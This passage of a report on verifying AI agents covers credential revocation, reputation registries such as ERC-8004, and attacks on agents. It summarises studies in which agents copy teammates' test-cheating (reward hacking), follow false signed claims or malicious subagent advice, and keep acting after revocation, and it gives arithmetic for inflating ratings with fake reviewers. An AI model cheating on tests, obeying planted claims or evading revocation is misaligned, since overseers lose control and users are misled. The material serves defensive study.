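| Give the delivery address | 1 hour | Ask an employee |
| Send drawings or pay a deposit | The latest published list | Refuse and try again later |

The sales agent can also supply the signed status list, so the purchasing agent doesn't have to download it and the testing firm learns nothing. The same age limits must apply, because a revoked agent would choose a list from before its revocation.

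### How long a revoked credential keeps working

Suppose the testing firm publishes a list every 15 minutes, verifiers keep each copy for 60 minutes, and a task takes 5 minutes. The worst case looks like this:

- **12:00.** The testing firm publishes a list and revokes the credential a moment later.
- **12:15.** A verifier downloads the old list just before the new one appears.
- **13:15.** The verifier accepts one last task just before its copy expires.
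- **13:20.** The task ends.

After its credential is revoked, an agent can keep acting for at most the publication interval plus the cache time plus the task length, or 80 minutes. At 40 actions a minute, it could take up to 3,200 actions in that time.

With a 10-minute credential and no status check, an agent can keep acting for at most 15 minutes after revocation (10 for the credential and 5 for the last task), or 600 actions. But each agent instance then needs 144 credentials a day, and the castings firm's five hundred instances need 72,000. Computing the signatures takes little computing power, but the issuer has to keep a signing key online at all times, where it is easier to steal. If the issuing service is down for more than ten minutes, every agent has to stop.

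This arrangement suits the castings firm's permission to sell better than the testing firm's result, which nobody needs to re-sign every ten minutes. For the test result, shortening the cache lifetime from 60 minutes to 5 would reduce the exposure to 25 minutes and 1,000 actions, but would require a small download every five minutes. Checking again immediately before each payment would also prevent the last task from making a payment based on an old approval.

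These figures count only the time after the issuer revokes the credential. If the castings firm takes two days to notice that somebody has stolen the key, the thief can take 115,200 actions that the figures leave out. An operator that already uses short-lived credentials would probably gain more from detecting theft sooner than from shortening the credentials' lifetimes further.

### When a revocation counts as complete

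The calculation also assumes that every verifier eventually gets the news. Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, studied what happens when some don't. Their setting is a network of gateways, programs that check an agent's permission before it uses a tool. They divide a revocation into six stages:

- **C0:** The issuer has recorded the revocation.
- **C1:** The issuer's software has queued a signed notice.
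- **C2:** The receiving server has acknowledged the notice.
- **C3:** The receiver has verified and stored it.
- **C4:** Every gateway has begun refusing the agent and has returned a receipt.
- **C5:** Separate checks on the tools show that no forbidden action took effect during a set period.

A revocation is complete only when C0, C4 and C5 all hold. The first four stages can look identical whether or not the notice later reaches the gateways, so evidence from those stages alone cannot show that the revocation is complete.

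The main experiment used 16 rented servers, including eight gateways and two receivers that each passed revocation notices to four gateways. The researchers revoked an agent's access and then sent 225 requests to create files or database rows. When everything worked, the gateways refused all 225. The researchers then blocked the connection between one receiver and its four gateways. That receiver still acknowledged and stored the notice, but its gateways let through all 112 requests they received, or 49.78% of the total, and every one took effect. The result was the same in all 30 rounds and in 30 more on a second set of servers. Once the researchers restored the connection, the gateways refused all requests again.

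The 49.78% figure is the share of requests assigned to the disconnected gateways. The study did not measure how often such failures happen in practice.

In a second experiment, a live agent running GPT-4.1-mini worked on ten file and database tasks, and the researchers revoked its access after its first tool call. When the gateways received the revocation notice, the agent made 31 further calls over 20 runs, and all of them failed. When the notice didn't reach the gateways, the agent made 344 further calls over 20 runs. The gateways allowed all of them, and 145 changed a file or database. The two totals aren't directly comparable, partly because the agent tended to give up once the gateways refused its calls. GPT-4.1-mini is also an old and rather weak model. It completed only 4 of 60 task runs correctly, and those 60 included runs without a revocation.

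Liu and colleagues also simulated ten ways of distributing revocations to 1,000 gateways. When 20% of the gateways couldn't get notices directly, only two approaches met all the criteria. In one, gateways regularly read a signed log and accepted about 51 outdated requests each. The other sent notices directly and had gateways pass them on to one another, which reduced the figure to 0.9. When 50% couldn't get notices directly, gateways using the second approach still accepted only 1.7 outdated requests each, but the approach exceeded the limit on messages.

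Status lists and credentials that expire after 60 seconds both failed the simulation's criteria, but this is weak evidence against them. The criteria required proof that a revocation notice had arrived, and a credential that expires never produces that proof. The simulation also assumed 750,000 bytes of status-list traffic per gateway, which seems high for a list that normally compresses to a few hundred bytes.

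The pump manufacturer can apply the six stages to its own gateways because it knows where they are and can demand receipts. The testing firm can't do this for all its credentials, because a status list is designed to hide who is checking a credential. When a credential is used between firms, the issuer can usually promise only a time by which old copies will have expired.

### Queued work and sub-agents

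An agent's work can continue after its credential ends. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes how the usual signs of a successful shutdown can mislead an operator.

| What the castings firm sees | What can still happen |
|---|---|
| The dispatch agent acknowledges a request to cancel | Work already under way finishes |
| The dispatch agent's program has stopped | A job it left in a queue runs an hour later |
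| The login service has revoked its token | Tokens created from it, and services that saved the earlier approval, still work |

Common tools for running agents only partly help operators stop them. *Airlock* (2026) finds that A2A has no command to cancel all tasks at once, so an operator has to list them and cancel each one, and each cancellation may fail. In Microsoft's Semantic Kernel, agents that have already received messages keep working after the operator cancels the job.

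Zhu and Wang's solution is a fence, a check at the last point where software can still stop an action. The castings firm could put the fence in its payment system. Before sending money, the system would check whether the authority behind the request was still current, even if someone had already approved the payment.

The test used a simulated action that was already scheduled when the shutdown began. Cancelling the task didn't stop the action in either of two trials, and revoking the authority without a fence didn't stop it in its one trial. Revoking the authority and adding a fence stopped the action in both trials. The fence also held in two further trials, one with a restart and one with a program that had loaded its data before the revocation. All the trials ran in local software with no outside services, so they show that the logic works, but not that a real payment company would implement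 it correctly.

Revocation also has to reach agents further down a chain of delegation. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* explains that a token is extremely hard to revoke if a verifier can check it without contacting anyone. An online check lets an operator cut off any branch of the chain, but it takes longer the deeper the chain goes.

Short lifetimes can add up along a chain. Suppose the castings firm gives the sales agent a 10-minute credential and revokes the agent's authority immediately afterwards. Just before that credential expires, the sales agent issues a 10-minute credential to the dispatch agent, which issues one to the booking agent just before its own expires. A verifier that checks only the last credential could still accept the booking agent almost 30 minutes after the revocation. If no credential may outlast the one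 above it, the limit is 10 minutes.

Stopping every agent below the revoked one can halt legitimate work. The booking agent might also work for a second foundry that has done nothing wrong. Zhu and Wang would let the agent continue a job only if the second foundry had independently authorised that same job and the agent explicitly switched to that authority. Without these conditions, the agent could finish the castings firm's revoked work under the second foundry's name.

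A revocation doesn't undo earlier payments. If the manufacturer and the castings firm later argue about the €24,000 deposit, they will need to know whether the credentials were valid when the manufacturer paid. The W3C standard lets issuers offer past versions of their status lists but doesn't require it, so the purchasing agent's record of each payment should include the signed list the agent used.

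## Building trust from agents' track records

After the castings deal, the manufacturer will know how the castings firm behaved once it had the money, which it couldn't have learned from any of the credentials. If the castings arrive three weeks late, the next buyer would like to know. A reputation system collects such reports from many customers and usually turns them into a reputation score. Some networks show this score alongside an agent's credentials. Others use it instead of credentials, mainly because any deal can produce a rating at almost no cost, while an audit takes weeks and small operators often can't afford one.

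### Fake customers and fresh starts

Reputation systems have two weaknesses that are much older than AI agents. One is the Sybil attack, in which one party creates many false identities and uses them to outvote everybody else. In *The Sybil Attack* (2002), John Douceur showed that, under realistic assumptions, a network can't rule this out unless a trusted authority vouches for the identities. The attack is especially easy with agents, because a program can create a thousand DIDs in seconds and use each one to post praise for the sales agent.

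In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001), Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick studied cheats who abandon an identity. If a new name is free, a firm that has cheated its customers can return the next day with a blank record. Other traders therefore have reason to distrust every newcomer, including honest ones, until it has earned some good ratings. Friedman and Resnick suggested free identifiers that each person can get only once. DIDs are also free, but one person can create many of them.

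A fraudster can also earn a good record honestly. Suppose it fills fifty orders of €500 without a complaint, then takes the manufacturer's €24,000 deposit and disappears. The fifty ratings were genuine, but they were very little evidence of what the fraudster would do with almost fifty times as much money at stake.

### How ERC-8004 records a rating

De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis (2025), in *ERC-8004*, proposed a standard way to keep agents' records on Ethereum and similar blockchains. It has three public registries:

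- The identity registry gives each agent a number and a link to a file that lists its services.
- The reputation registry stores customers' ratings.
- The validation registry is for the results of independent checks, such as hardware attestation or a second run of the same job.

According to The Block's *Ethereum to launch standard for AI agent economy on mainnet this week*, De Rossi is head of AI at MetaMask, a cryptocurrency wallet, and Crapis is AI lead at the Ethereum Foundation. The identity and reputation registries went live on Ethereum on 29 January 2026. A few days later they also opened on BNB Smart Chain and Base, two networks with much lower fees.

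Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, describe how the live version works. In the castings deal, a rating would travel like this:

1. The castings firm registers its sales agent and receives a number for it.
2. After delivery, the purchasing agent sends the reputation registry that number, a value such as 92, and up to two tags that name what it is rating. It can add a link to a file with more detail, including proof of payment.
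3. The registry checks that the sender is not the sales agent's registered owner or operator. It doesn't check whether the sender has ever dealt with the agent.
4. It stores the value and tags. The purchasing agent can later withdraw the rating, which marks it without deleting it, and anyone can attach a reply.
5. The next buyer gives the registry a list of reviewers it wants to hear from and, optionally, a tag. The registry returns the average of their ratings.

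De Rossi and colleagues originally required the rated agent to authorise each reviewer in advance. A later draft on Ethereum's standards site kept that rule and limited scores to between 0 and 100. The live version drops the authorisation and accepts almost any positive or negative number. Under the old rule, a dishonest agent could authorise its own fake customers and refuse unhappy ones. The wider range also lets reviewers record other measurements. SATI's *Agent Reputation Guide*, for example, stores an uptime of 99.77% as 9977 with two decimal places. But without authorisation, a competitor that has never bought anything can leave a rating.

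The validation registry is the part of ERC-8004 best suited to holding an outside test result, but it has been slow to launch. In April, QuickNode's *Contract addresses + ABIs* (2026) listed it as running only on test networks and pending on every main network while a working group settled how it should handle hardware attestation. Xiong and colleagues found no live copy by 13 May. In July, 0G Labs (2026) reported that the official address list now included its network, but only for identity and reputation. A participant in the forum discussion of *ERC-8126*, a related proposal, also confirmed that ERC-8004 was still a draft and that its validation registry was still changing. Anyone who plans to use the registry should therefore check the current address list first.

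### What the registries contained

Xiong and colleagues collected every registration and rating on the three networks up to 13 May 2026.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file that lists a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Ratings with no evidence of an interaction | 98.7% | 100% | 99.3% |
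| Reviewers flagged as Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left after removing flagged ones | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

Most of the 173,473 registrations are placeholders or copies. On Ethereum, 53% have no link to a file. A single description of a trading agent accounts for more than 49,000 registrations, nearly all on BNB Smart Chain. A service listed in a file may not work, so the share of usable agents may be even lower than the table suggests. But an empty registration isn't necessarily suspicious. For example, one account on Base, associated with a platform called Nookplot, registered 6,975 agents and transferred 6,909 of them to separate addresses.

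The researchers counted a rating as having evidence if its linked file named a payment or a task. They also looked for payments that reviewers hadn't mentioned. Agents often pay each other through x402, a protocol for web payments, which are usually made in a digital currency tied to the dollar. Only 6.2% of the reviewers on Base had sent any x402 payment during the study. Some of the others may have used free services or paid another way, but most of the ratings clearly didn't come from x402 customers.

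The values also measure different things. On Ethereum, the median rating tagged "review" is 4, but a quarter of these ratings are 86 or higher because some reviewers rate out of 5 and others out of 100. On Base, 730 values above 100 are revenue amounts. According to SATI's guide, catalogues should convert one star to 20 and two stars to 40, which would help if everyone did it.

### How shared funding exposes fake reviewers

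A new wallet usually needs a little of the network's currency to pay fees, and the blockchain records who sent the first payment. Xiong and colleagues traced the reviewers' wallets back through these first payments. When several reviewers' wallets led back to the same original wallet, on one network or across several, the researchers flagged all of those reviewers as Sybils.

This method can flag honest reviewers. Two strangers who buy their first currency at the same large exchange may look like one party because both received it from the exchange's wallet. The researchers excluded funders that are programs, but exchanges commonly pay out from ordinary wallets, and the paper describes no step for removing those. A marketplace that pays its customers' first fees would also make them look like one party. The method misses attackers who fund each wallet from a different source.

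The study's payment data give some reason to worry that the method flags honest reviewers. On Base, 770 ratings claimed a payment, and the method flagged 92.6% of them, the same share as among ratings with no evidence. Xiong and colleagues take this as a sign that a claimed payment means little, because nobody checks it. But 669 of the 770 ratings cite a real payment, nearly always into the same marketplace's escrow account, so at least 612 of the flagged ratings cite real payments. Attackers may have bought from themselves or copied other people's payment numbers, but some of these reviewers could also be ordinary customers of the marketplace.

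The reviewers' behaviour is more convincing evidence, because some of them were clearly not independent customers. On Base, one operator funded 80 wallets through the same program. Every wallet gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of the wallets never did anything again. On BNB Smart Chain, 20 reviewers with the same funder wrote 21,863 ratings, about three quarters of the network's total.

Not all the flagged reviewers were trying to promote an agent. Among agents that also had unflagged ratings, the flagged ratings raised the typical score by 11 points on Ethereum but lowered it by 9 on BNB Smart Chain. Some of the flagged reviewers may be automated services whose owners consider them honest surveys. The percentages in the table are probably best read as the share of reviewers whose independence is in doubt, rather than the share who are frauds.

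ERC-8004 warns that Sybil attacks remain possible, and it does not claim that the raw average rating is trustworthy. It expects other organisations to build reputation systems on top of the standard, and it lets buyers choose whose ratings to count. The manufacturer could name ten valve makers it knows, much as it names the issuers it accepts, but perhaps none of the ten has ever bought from the castings firm.

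Outside services have begun to score agents. The ERC-8004 explorer run by QuickNode (2026), a blockchain infrastructure company, ignores ratings outside the range of 0 to 100 and those with unsuitable tags. The remaining feedback makes up half of an agent's score, and measures of Sybil resistance, reliability and validation make up the rest. Other services may filter ratings less carefully. HOL's *HCS-25 (Signal)* describes a scoring standard that imports an agent's average ERC-8004 rating and the number of ratings. If services using the standard don't filter the ratings first, a false average on one network could raise an agent's score elsewhere.

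### Raising a score for three cents

Suppose the sales agent has 20 ratings that average 85, and many buyers insist on 90. The castings firm could create new wallets and have each one give its agent the top score of 100. Xiong and colleagues calculate how many top ratings, *k*, this takes:

***k* = ⌈*n*(τ − *m*) / (*v*_max − τ)⌉**

Here *n* is the number of existing ratings, *m* is their average, τ is the target and *v*_max is the highest rating allowed. The outer brackets mean rounding up.

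An attacker needs ten new ratings of 100 to raise the average of 20 existing ratings from 85 to 90, since (20 × 85 + 10 × 100) / 30 = 90. The median fee for a rating on Base was $0.0027, so the attack costs about 3 cents. On Ethereum it would cost about 55 cents.

A long honest record doesn't help much. With 200 ratings instead of 20, the firm would need 100 top ratings, which would cost 27 cents on Base. A rival could also use the method to lower the average. Five ratings of zero would pull the original 20-rating average from 85 down to 68.

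These figures assume a maximum of 100, but the live registry has no such limit. A single rating of 190 would raise the sales agent's average to 90. Xiong and colleagues calculate that the most-rated agent in their data, which has 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, would see its average fall to zero after one rating of about −155,000.

Many agents have so few ratings that even the capped attack is trivial. On each network, the median agent in the researchers' sample needed only one top rating to reach 90. The researchers put the median payment to agents on Base at 70 cents, or 259 times the cost of a rating there, so most of these agents have very little money at stake so far. Someone seeking a €24,000 deposit could afford a much more careful attack.

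### Which repairs would stop it

Xiong and colleagues recommend six changes to ERC-8004. The table tests each one against the ten top ratings.

| Repair | Effect on the attack |
|---|---|
| Separate working agents from empty registrations | None, because the sales agent works |
| Give each tag a unit and a permitted range | Blocks the single rating of 190, but not ten ratings of 100 |
| Use a median or trimmed average, and limit each reviewer's influence | Uncertain; ten wallets get around the limit |
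| Require evidence of a real interaction | The castings firm has to buy from itself ten times |
| Make influence cost more when more is at stake | Stops the attack if the cost exceeds the gain |
| Group reviewers by funder or confirmed identity, and limit each group | Stops the attack unless the firm can find ten separate funders or identities |

A median prevents one absurd value from deciding the score, but it can be easier to move than an average. If ten of the existing ratings are 80 and ten are 90, the median is 85, and a single top rating raises it to 90. If all 20 are 85, the firm needs 20 top ratings to raise the median, but they cost only about 5 cents.

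Requiring a payment works better against smears than against self-promotion. A rival that wants to leave five bad ratings would have to pay the castings firm five times, but the castings firm can pay itself and lose only the fees. The registry would also have to confirm that each payment reached the rated agent's wallet before the rating, as Xiong and colleagues suggest, or reviewers could still cite other people's payments.

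In the standard's discussion thread, *ERC-8004*, the developer of AgentBond proposes basing reputation on completed payments, disputes and forfeited deposits, arguing that nobody can fake this record because every entry is a blockchain transaction. But the castings firm could act as its own customer, complete thirty invented jobs and never have a dispute. The deterrent is the money the firm wouldn't get back. If a marketplace kept 5% of each sale, €80,000 of invented sales would cost €4,000, and a fraudster might pay that to collect a €24,000 deposit.

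AgentBond's other idea is more useful here. An agent locks up some of its own money before a job, and the customer receives it if the agent fails. If the castings firm locked up €24,000, the manufacturer could worry much less about the score, as long as someone neutral decided what counted as failure.

The sixth repair has the best chance of stopping the attack. Grouping by funder catches careless attackers, but a careful one can evade it by opening accounts at several exchanges. Grouping by confirmed identity is much stronger. If the registry counted a rating only when the reviewer showed a legal identity credential from an accepted issuer, the castings firm would need ten companies to praise it, and setting those up costs far more than 3 cents. This restores the trusted authority that Douceur considered necessary, so a network built on reputation to avoid credentials would still need them.

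Reviewers might not want competitors to see where they buy. *Anonymous Credentials for Trustless Agents (ACTA)* proposes a privacy layer on top of ERC-8004 that lets reviewers submit feedback without linking it to their address. It uses nullifiers, codes that are identical whenever the same credential is used for the same purpose. The registry could then reject a second rating from the same company without learning which company it is.

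### Scores that a named party signs

A named organisation can also collect the evidence, compute a score and sign it. The signed score is then another credential, and each verifier can decide whether to accept its issuer. Most of what is known about two such systems, MolTrust and OpenA2A, comes from their developers' descriptions.

Kroehl (2026), in *Trust Without Trusting*, describes MolTrust, a Swiss registry that began operating in March 2026. Agents record their dealings in files that both sides sign, and the registry computes a trust score from them. An operator can then instruct its agent to avoid any counterparty with a score below 60, for example. Kroehl lists three defences against Sybil attacks:

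- Both agents have to sign the record of a deal.
- An agent takes a heavy penalty if its endorsements come from fewer than three business sectors.
- Violations stay with the operator when it registers a new agent.

Kroehl argues that the two signatures force an attacker to steal a key. An attacker would need to do so to invent a deal with an honest company, but an operator with two agents already has both keys. The sector rule makes endorsements take more work to fake, but it could also penalise an honest foundry whose customers all make pumps. Carrying violations over to new agents is a good way to stop operators from escaping their records, as long as they can't also create new DIDs for themselves. MolTrust also looks for agents whose endorsers overlap by at least 80%, but an attacker who knows the threshold can stay below it. Kroehl acknowledges that one organisation runs the registry,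 which has only dozens of agents, and that nobody has tested the defences under attack.

OpenA2A relies much less on what customers think. Fane (2026), in *OpenA2A Agent Identity Protocol (AIP)*, an individual IETF draft, computes a score between 0 and 1 from nine factors:

| Factor | Weight |
|---|---|
| Successful signature checks | 25% |
| Availability | 15% |
| Successful actions | 15% |
| Security alerts | 15% |
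| Compliance | 10% |
| Isolation from other software | 10% |
| Age and history | 5% |
| Consistent behaviour | 3% |
| Ratings from people | 2% |

The provider that manages the agent's identity signs the score. In Fane's example, the credential is valid for one day. A score of 0.90 or more makes an agent eligible for sensitive work such as payments.

Customer reviews, whether fake or genuine, would have little effect on an agent's score in this system. If every customer gave the sales agent the lowest rating and it scored perfectly on everything else, its overall score would still be 0.98. If the complaints also reduced its security score to zero, its overall score would be 0.83, which the draft treats as suitable for normal operations.

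The formula also favors newcomers. It leaves out factors with no data and spreads their weight over the rest, so an agent with perfect signature checks and availability, and no other data, scores 1.0. It then multiplies each factor by a confidence value that depends on how much data there is. As a result, an agent's first successful actions can lower its score. If the confidence in the factor for completed actions is 0.2, for example, the score falls from 1.0 to 0.78. Requiring a minimum amount of data for each level would solve this.

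Fane requires the provider to compute the score from inputs that others can verify, which at least prevents an agent from rating itself. But the draft doesn't require the provider to be independent of the operator, so the castings firm could run the server that scores its own agent.

### When a record adds to a credential

Customers' reports are most useful for failures that are fairly common and visible to customers. The testing firm never examined whether the castings arrive on time or match the drawings, but every buyer finds out. Reports also keep coming after the test date, so a sudden run of complaints could alert the testing firm to a problem months before the next test.

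A clean record is much weaker evidence about confidentiality, because customers may not notice leaks. Suppose 200 customers have bought from the sales agent and none has reported a leak. If customers noticed every leak, the manufacturer could be 95% confident that leaks occur in fewer than about 1.5% of deals. But if they noticed only one leak in ten, the same record would be consistent with leaks in almost 15% of deals. The confidentiality test is better evidence because the testing firm could see every disclosure.

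An agent's ratings may also predate a change in its software or owner. An ERC-8004 rating has no dedicated field for the agent's release, so praise for release 3 still counts after the castings firm installs release 4.2. The agent's number is also a token that the owner can sell, and the ratings stay with the number, so a fraudster could buy an agent with a good record. The purchasing agent should check that the token's current owner is the company in the legal identity credential, and ignore ratings from before that company bought it.

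Credentials can make a reputation system fairer. A new foundry with an independent test result can offer some evidence on its first day, without years of ratings. A legal identity credential also lets reviewers attach their reports to the company instead of the agent. The company could still close and reopen under another name, but this is slower and more expensive than creating a DID and leaves traces in the company register.

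For the castings deal, the manufacturer could use a rule like this:

```
count a rating only if:
    the reviewer has an accepted legal identity credential
    the reviewer is independent of the castings firm
    the order was worth at least €20,000
    the order was completed in the past 12 months

a good record may:   support paying the deposit
a bad record may:    block the deposit or alert an employee
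no record may:       replace the confidentiality test
```

Perhaps only two or three ratings would pass this filter. The purchasing agent should then treat the castings firm as a newcomer and offer to pay on delivery, even if its public score is 99.

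## Judging what a valid credential guarantees

Suppose the sales agent passes every check. Its signatures are valid, its issuers are on the accepted list, and none of them has revoked its credentials. The manufacturer still has to decide what to conclude, because a valid credential supports some conclusions much better than others.

| Conclusion | Evidence for it | What could still make it wrong |
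|---|---|---|
| The issuer signed this | The signature matches the issuer's public key | Someone stole the issuer's key |
| The holder controls the key | The holder signed a fresh random number | Someone copied the holder's key |
| The declared software is running | A hardware report, a replay or a proof of the computation | A flawed chip, a careless auditor or an incomplete list of tools |
| The agent passed a test on a certain date | The testing firm's signed statement | The test was weak, or the testing firm lied |
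| The agent will behave well now | All of the above, plus judgement | Anything the test didn't cover |

Mathematical checks are enough to establish the claims in the first two rows, unless someone has stolen the keys. The next two usually also require trust in a chip maker, an auditor or the testing firm, and the last row is a forecast.

*Who Governs the Machine?* (Kurtz and Krawiecka, 2026) explains why evidence about an agent's software doesn't establish how the agent will behave. It distinguishes substrate attestation, which covers the hardware and software an agent runs on, from behavioural attestation, which would cover what the agent does. For a simple program the two are almost the same, since anyone who knows that an invoicing program adds 20% tax can predict what it will do with the next invoice. An agent works out its next step as it goes, so a verified agent on a verified machine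 can still send a drawing to the wrong customer. Kurtz and Krawiecka emphasise that agents are non-deterministic, but a perfectly repeatable model would have much the same problem, because nobody can test it on every possible message in advance.

A good test narrows the gap. The sales agent disclosed a drawing in 2 of 400 attempts. If the attempts were independent, the true rate is at most about 1.6%, at 95% confidence. That bound applies only to attacks like the ones in the test. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) therefore keeps a "bounded reliability claim" separate from the credential that establishes who is acting and with what authority.

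### A valid signature on a false claim

A signature can even make a false statement more convincing. In *Standing, Not Truth*, Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026) gave agents 72 choices between two competing software packages. The publisher of the package with the weaker record had added one false sentence about its competitor, such as a claim that the other package was no longer being developed and that its own package was the official successor. The sentence contained no instructions, and the publisher posted it under its own name. In one case, the stronger package had a release fourteen months newer and 69 times as many weekly downloads.

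The agent chose the attacker's package in all 72 cases. With a valid signature attached, it did so in 69, and in 36 replies it cited the signature as a reason to believe the claim. But the signature showed only who had published the package, so it was no evidence about the competitor.

Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small model, produced the perfect score. Across 13 other models, the attack worked in 50.7% of decisions, ranging from 0% to 87.5%. More capable models weren't reliably safer. When the agent had to call an installation tool, GPT-5.5 never picked the attacker's package, while Claude Opus 5 picked it in 43 of 72 cases.

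A rival foundry could try this on the purchasing agent by showing a genuine legal identity and a genuine test result, along with a signed note that the castings firm has stopped making valve bodies.

Louck and colleagues propose that software check whether a speaker has standing, meaning that it is entitled to make the claim. For example, a publisher may describe its own package, but only the platform or someone it designates may declare another package obsolete. Software can check standing without knowing whether the claim is true. The manufacturer's list of accepted issuers already does this for fixed fields, but a claim written in a free-text note bypasses the list.

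The researchers rewrote each description as a quotation from its publisher to show the agent who was speaking, but the attack still worked in all 72 cases. Adding a warning that nobody had checked the statements reduced the number to 51.

Their remedy is to have a second model delete any claims about competitors that the publisher has no standing to make, before the agent chooses. This stopped 130 of the 131 attacks that had worked on two models. It changed none of 348 choices between honest packages, partly because it deleted text in only three of them. With the attacker's claim deleted, the 13 other models still chose the attacker's package in about 10% of the cases where the attack had worked. Some of those models may have preferred the package anyway, since the models still chose it in 6.6% of cases after the researchers deleted its whole description.

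The remedy has several limits:

- A publisher may still lie about its own product, because it has standing to describe it.
- The check doesn't cover false advice about how to choose, such as "always pick the foundry with the newest furnace".
- It can delete a true security warning unless the platform has authorised the people who issue such warnings.
- It matches products by name, so it once mistook part of a package's name for a reference to a competitor.

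The researchers also wrote the attacks themselves, so the study doesn't show how common such claims are. The purchasing agent's simplest protection is to ignore whatever one supplier writes about another.

### When a name outweighs the evidence

*Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) studies orchestrators, which are agents that hand out work to other agents. In each of 1,890 tasks, an orchestrator could consult four subagents. Three served the user, and the researchers gave the fourth a risky goal, such as following a malicious instruction hidden in a file. The orchestrator could see labels describing the subagents' models, which the researchers swapped or hid in some tasks. They ran the tasks on 16 systems, each combining a model with a program for running agents.

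Even when another subagent contradicted the risky advice, the orchestrator acted on it in 72.0% of cases on average. Labels also influenced which subagents the orchestrator relied on. It obtained the risky response in 25.9% of tasks when labels accurately showed which subagents belonged to its own model family, and in 74.6% when those labels were reversed.

Some of that increase may come from the mix of models, which changed along with the labels in the paper's examples. The benchmark doesn't appear to vary the two independently. The 72.0% figure doesn't depend on this comparison.

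The researchers then tried proving to the orchestrator that the identities were genuine and, separately, hiding them. They used one orchestrator, MiniMax-M3, in three agent programs. The table gives the average harm at the end of a task, with higher scores being worse.

| Agent program | No change | Identities proved genuine | Identities hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode | 17.6 | 24.1 | 18.1 |
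| OpenClaw | 16.7 | 16.9 | 14.4 |
| Pi | 20.6 | 23.4 | 22.1 |

Mao and colleagues conclude that attestation makes a risky subagent's label more credible, but the increase is tiny in OpenClaw. Hiding identities improved 20 of 24 measures overall, including how often the orchestrator missed a risk, though it led to slightly more harm in the other two programs. These results are a reason to be careful with verified names, but not a reliable estimate of the harm they cause.

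The manufacturer can get most of the benefit of both approaches if the code that checks each supplier's legal identity passes only "identity: verified" to the model comparing the offers. The supplier's name is added back when someone has to sign a contract.

The code should also finish its checks before the agent acts. When the orchestrator had heard from all four subagents and received contradicting evidence, the risk still spread in 13.4% of tasks if the correction came before the first action and in 56.5% if it came after.

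### Agents that pass alone and fail together

The testing firm attacked one sales agent at a time, but the castings firm runs five hundred instances that may share notes. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) gives some reason to worry about this. Its agents worked on programming problems with a faulty test, which they could pass only by cheating in a way their instructions forbade. Most of the experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna.

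When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could read a record of their teammates' earlier work. Among agents who saw that a teammate had cheated and that the system had accepted the result, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

Cheating spread even when it was caught. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the record copied it. Vaid also placed a single cheater in networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see six neighbours' work. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

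Some results are more encouraging. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. A warning from an honest teammate also helped if it came early. Of the warned agents, 20% copied a cheat that the system hadn't labelled, compared with 82% when the system had already accepted it. The cheating also didn't always persist. A fresh agent that took over with only the first agent's notes cheated about as often as one whose predecessor had seen no cheat.

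All the tasks involved programming, so we don't know how far the results apply to sales. But suppose one sales agent wins an order by showing a customer somebody else's drawing, and the castings firm's shared record lists the deal as "won". Other instances of the agent might copy the tactic, and a test of one agent with an empty record would not reveal the problem.

Teams can also become less careful without copying anyone. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked agents to write software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions set a safety target and a cost target that no program could meet at once. The researchers compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight programmers running the same model.

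With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the team's software had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, the same model's team scored only 3 points lower on safety than the single agent. The team's behavior therefore couldn't be predicted from a test of one agent or from a test of the team on a different task.

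In the sepsis task, much of the gap came from diffusion of responsibility. Each agent did its own part, and the team was less likely to test the finished program or fix the harm it found. Having agents review each other's work didn't reliably help. The most reliable remedy was to put one agent in charge of safety and have the manager write a safety specification for everyone. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models. The two targets also conflicted, so a lower safety score partly reflects a different trade-off between them rather than worse work.

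Kurtz and Krawiecka describe a similar composition problem with tools, where components that are harmless separately can leak data when an agent combines them. Nobody can test every combination. Even 20 certified agents can form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three. The testing firm could instead test the sales agent in the group it normally works in, with at least one successful violation planted in the shared record. The credential could then include two more lines:

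```
tested with:  dispatch agent 2.0, booking agent 1.3, shared sales record
safety lead:  one agent may block any transfer of drawings
```

### The false security objection

A buyer who sees a valid credential may take a risk it would otherwise have avoided. Suppose the manufacturer believes there is a 4% chance that an unknown supplier will keep its deposit, so it pays only €5,000 in advance. Its expected loss is €200. A good credential reduces the chance to 1%, and the manufacturer now pays €24,000. Its expected loss rises to €240, even though the supplier is only a quarter as likely to keep the deposit. The larger deposit could still be sensible if it gets the manufacturer a better price, but it is a mistake if the manufacturer thinks the risk has disappeared.

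Credentials have four main benefits, and the objection affects them differently. It weakens **attribution** least, because attribution is useful even when the agent misbehaves. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) requires that other organisations be able to trace every action to the identity and model that produced it. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) proposes records that also identify the person who authorised the action. If the castings firm denies having agreed to a price, such a record is good evidence that it did. The main danger is a stolen key, which makes the record identify the wrong party.

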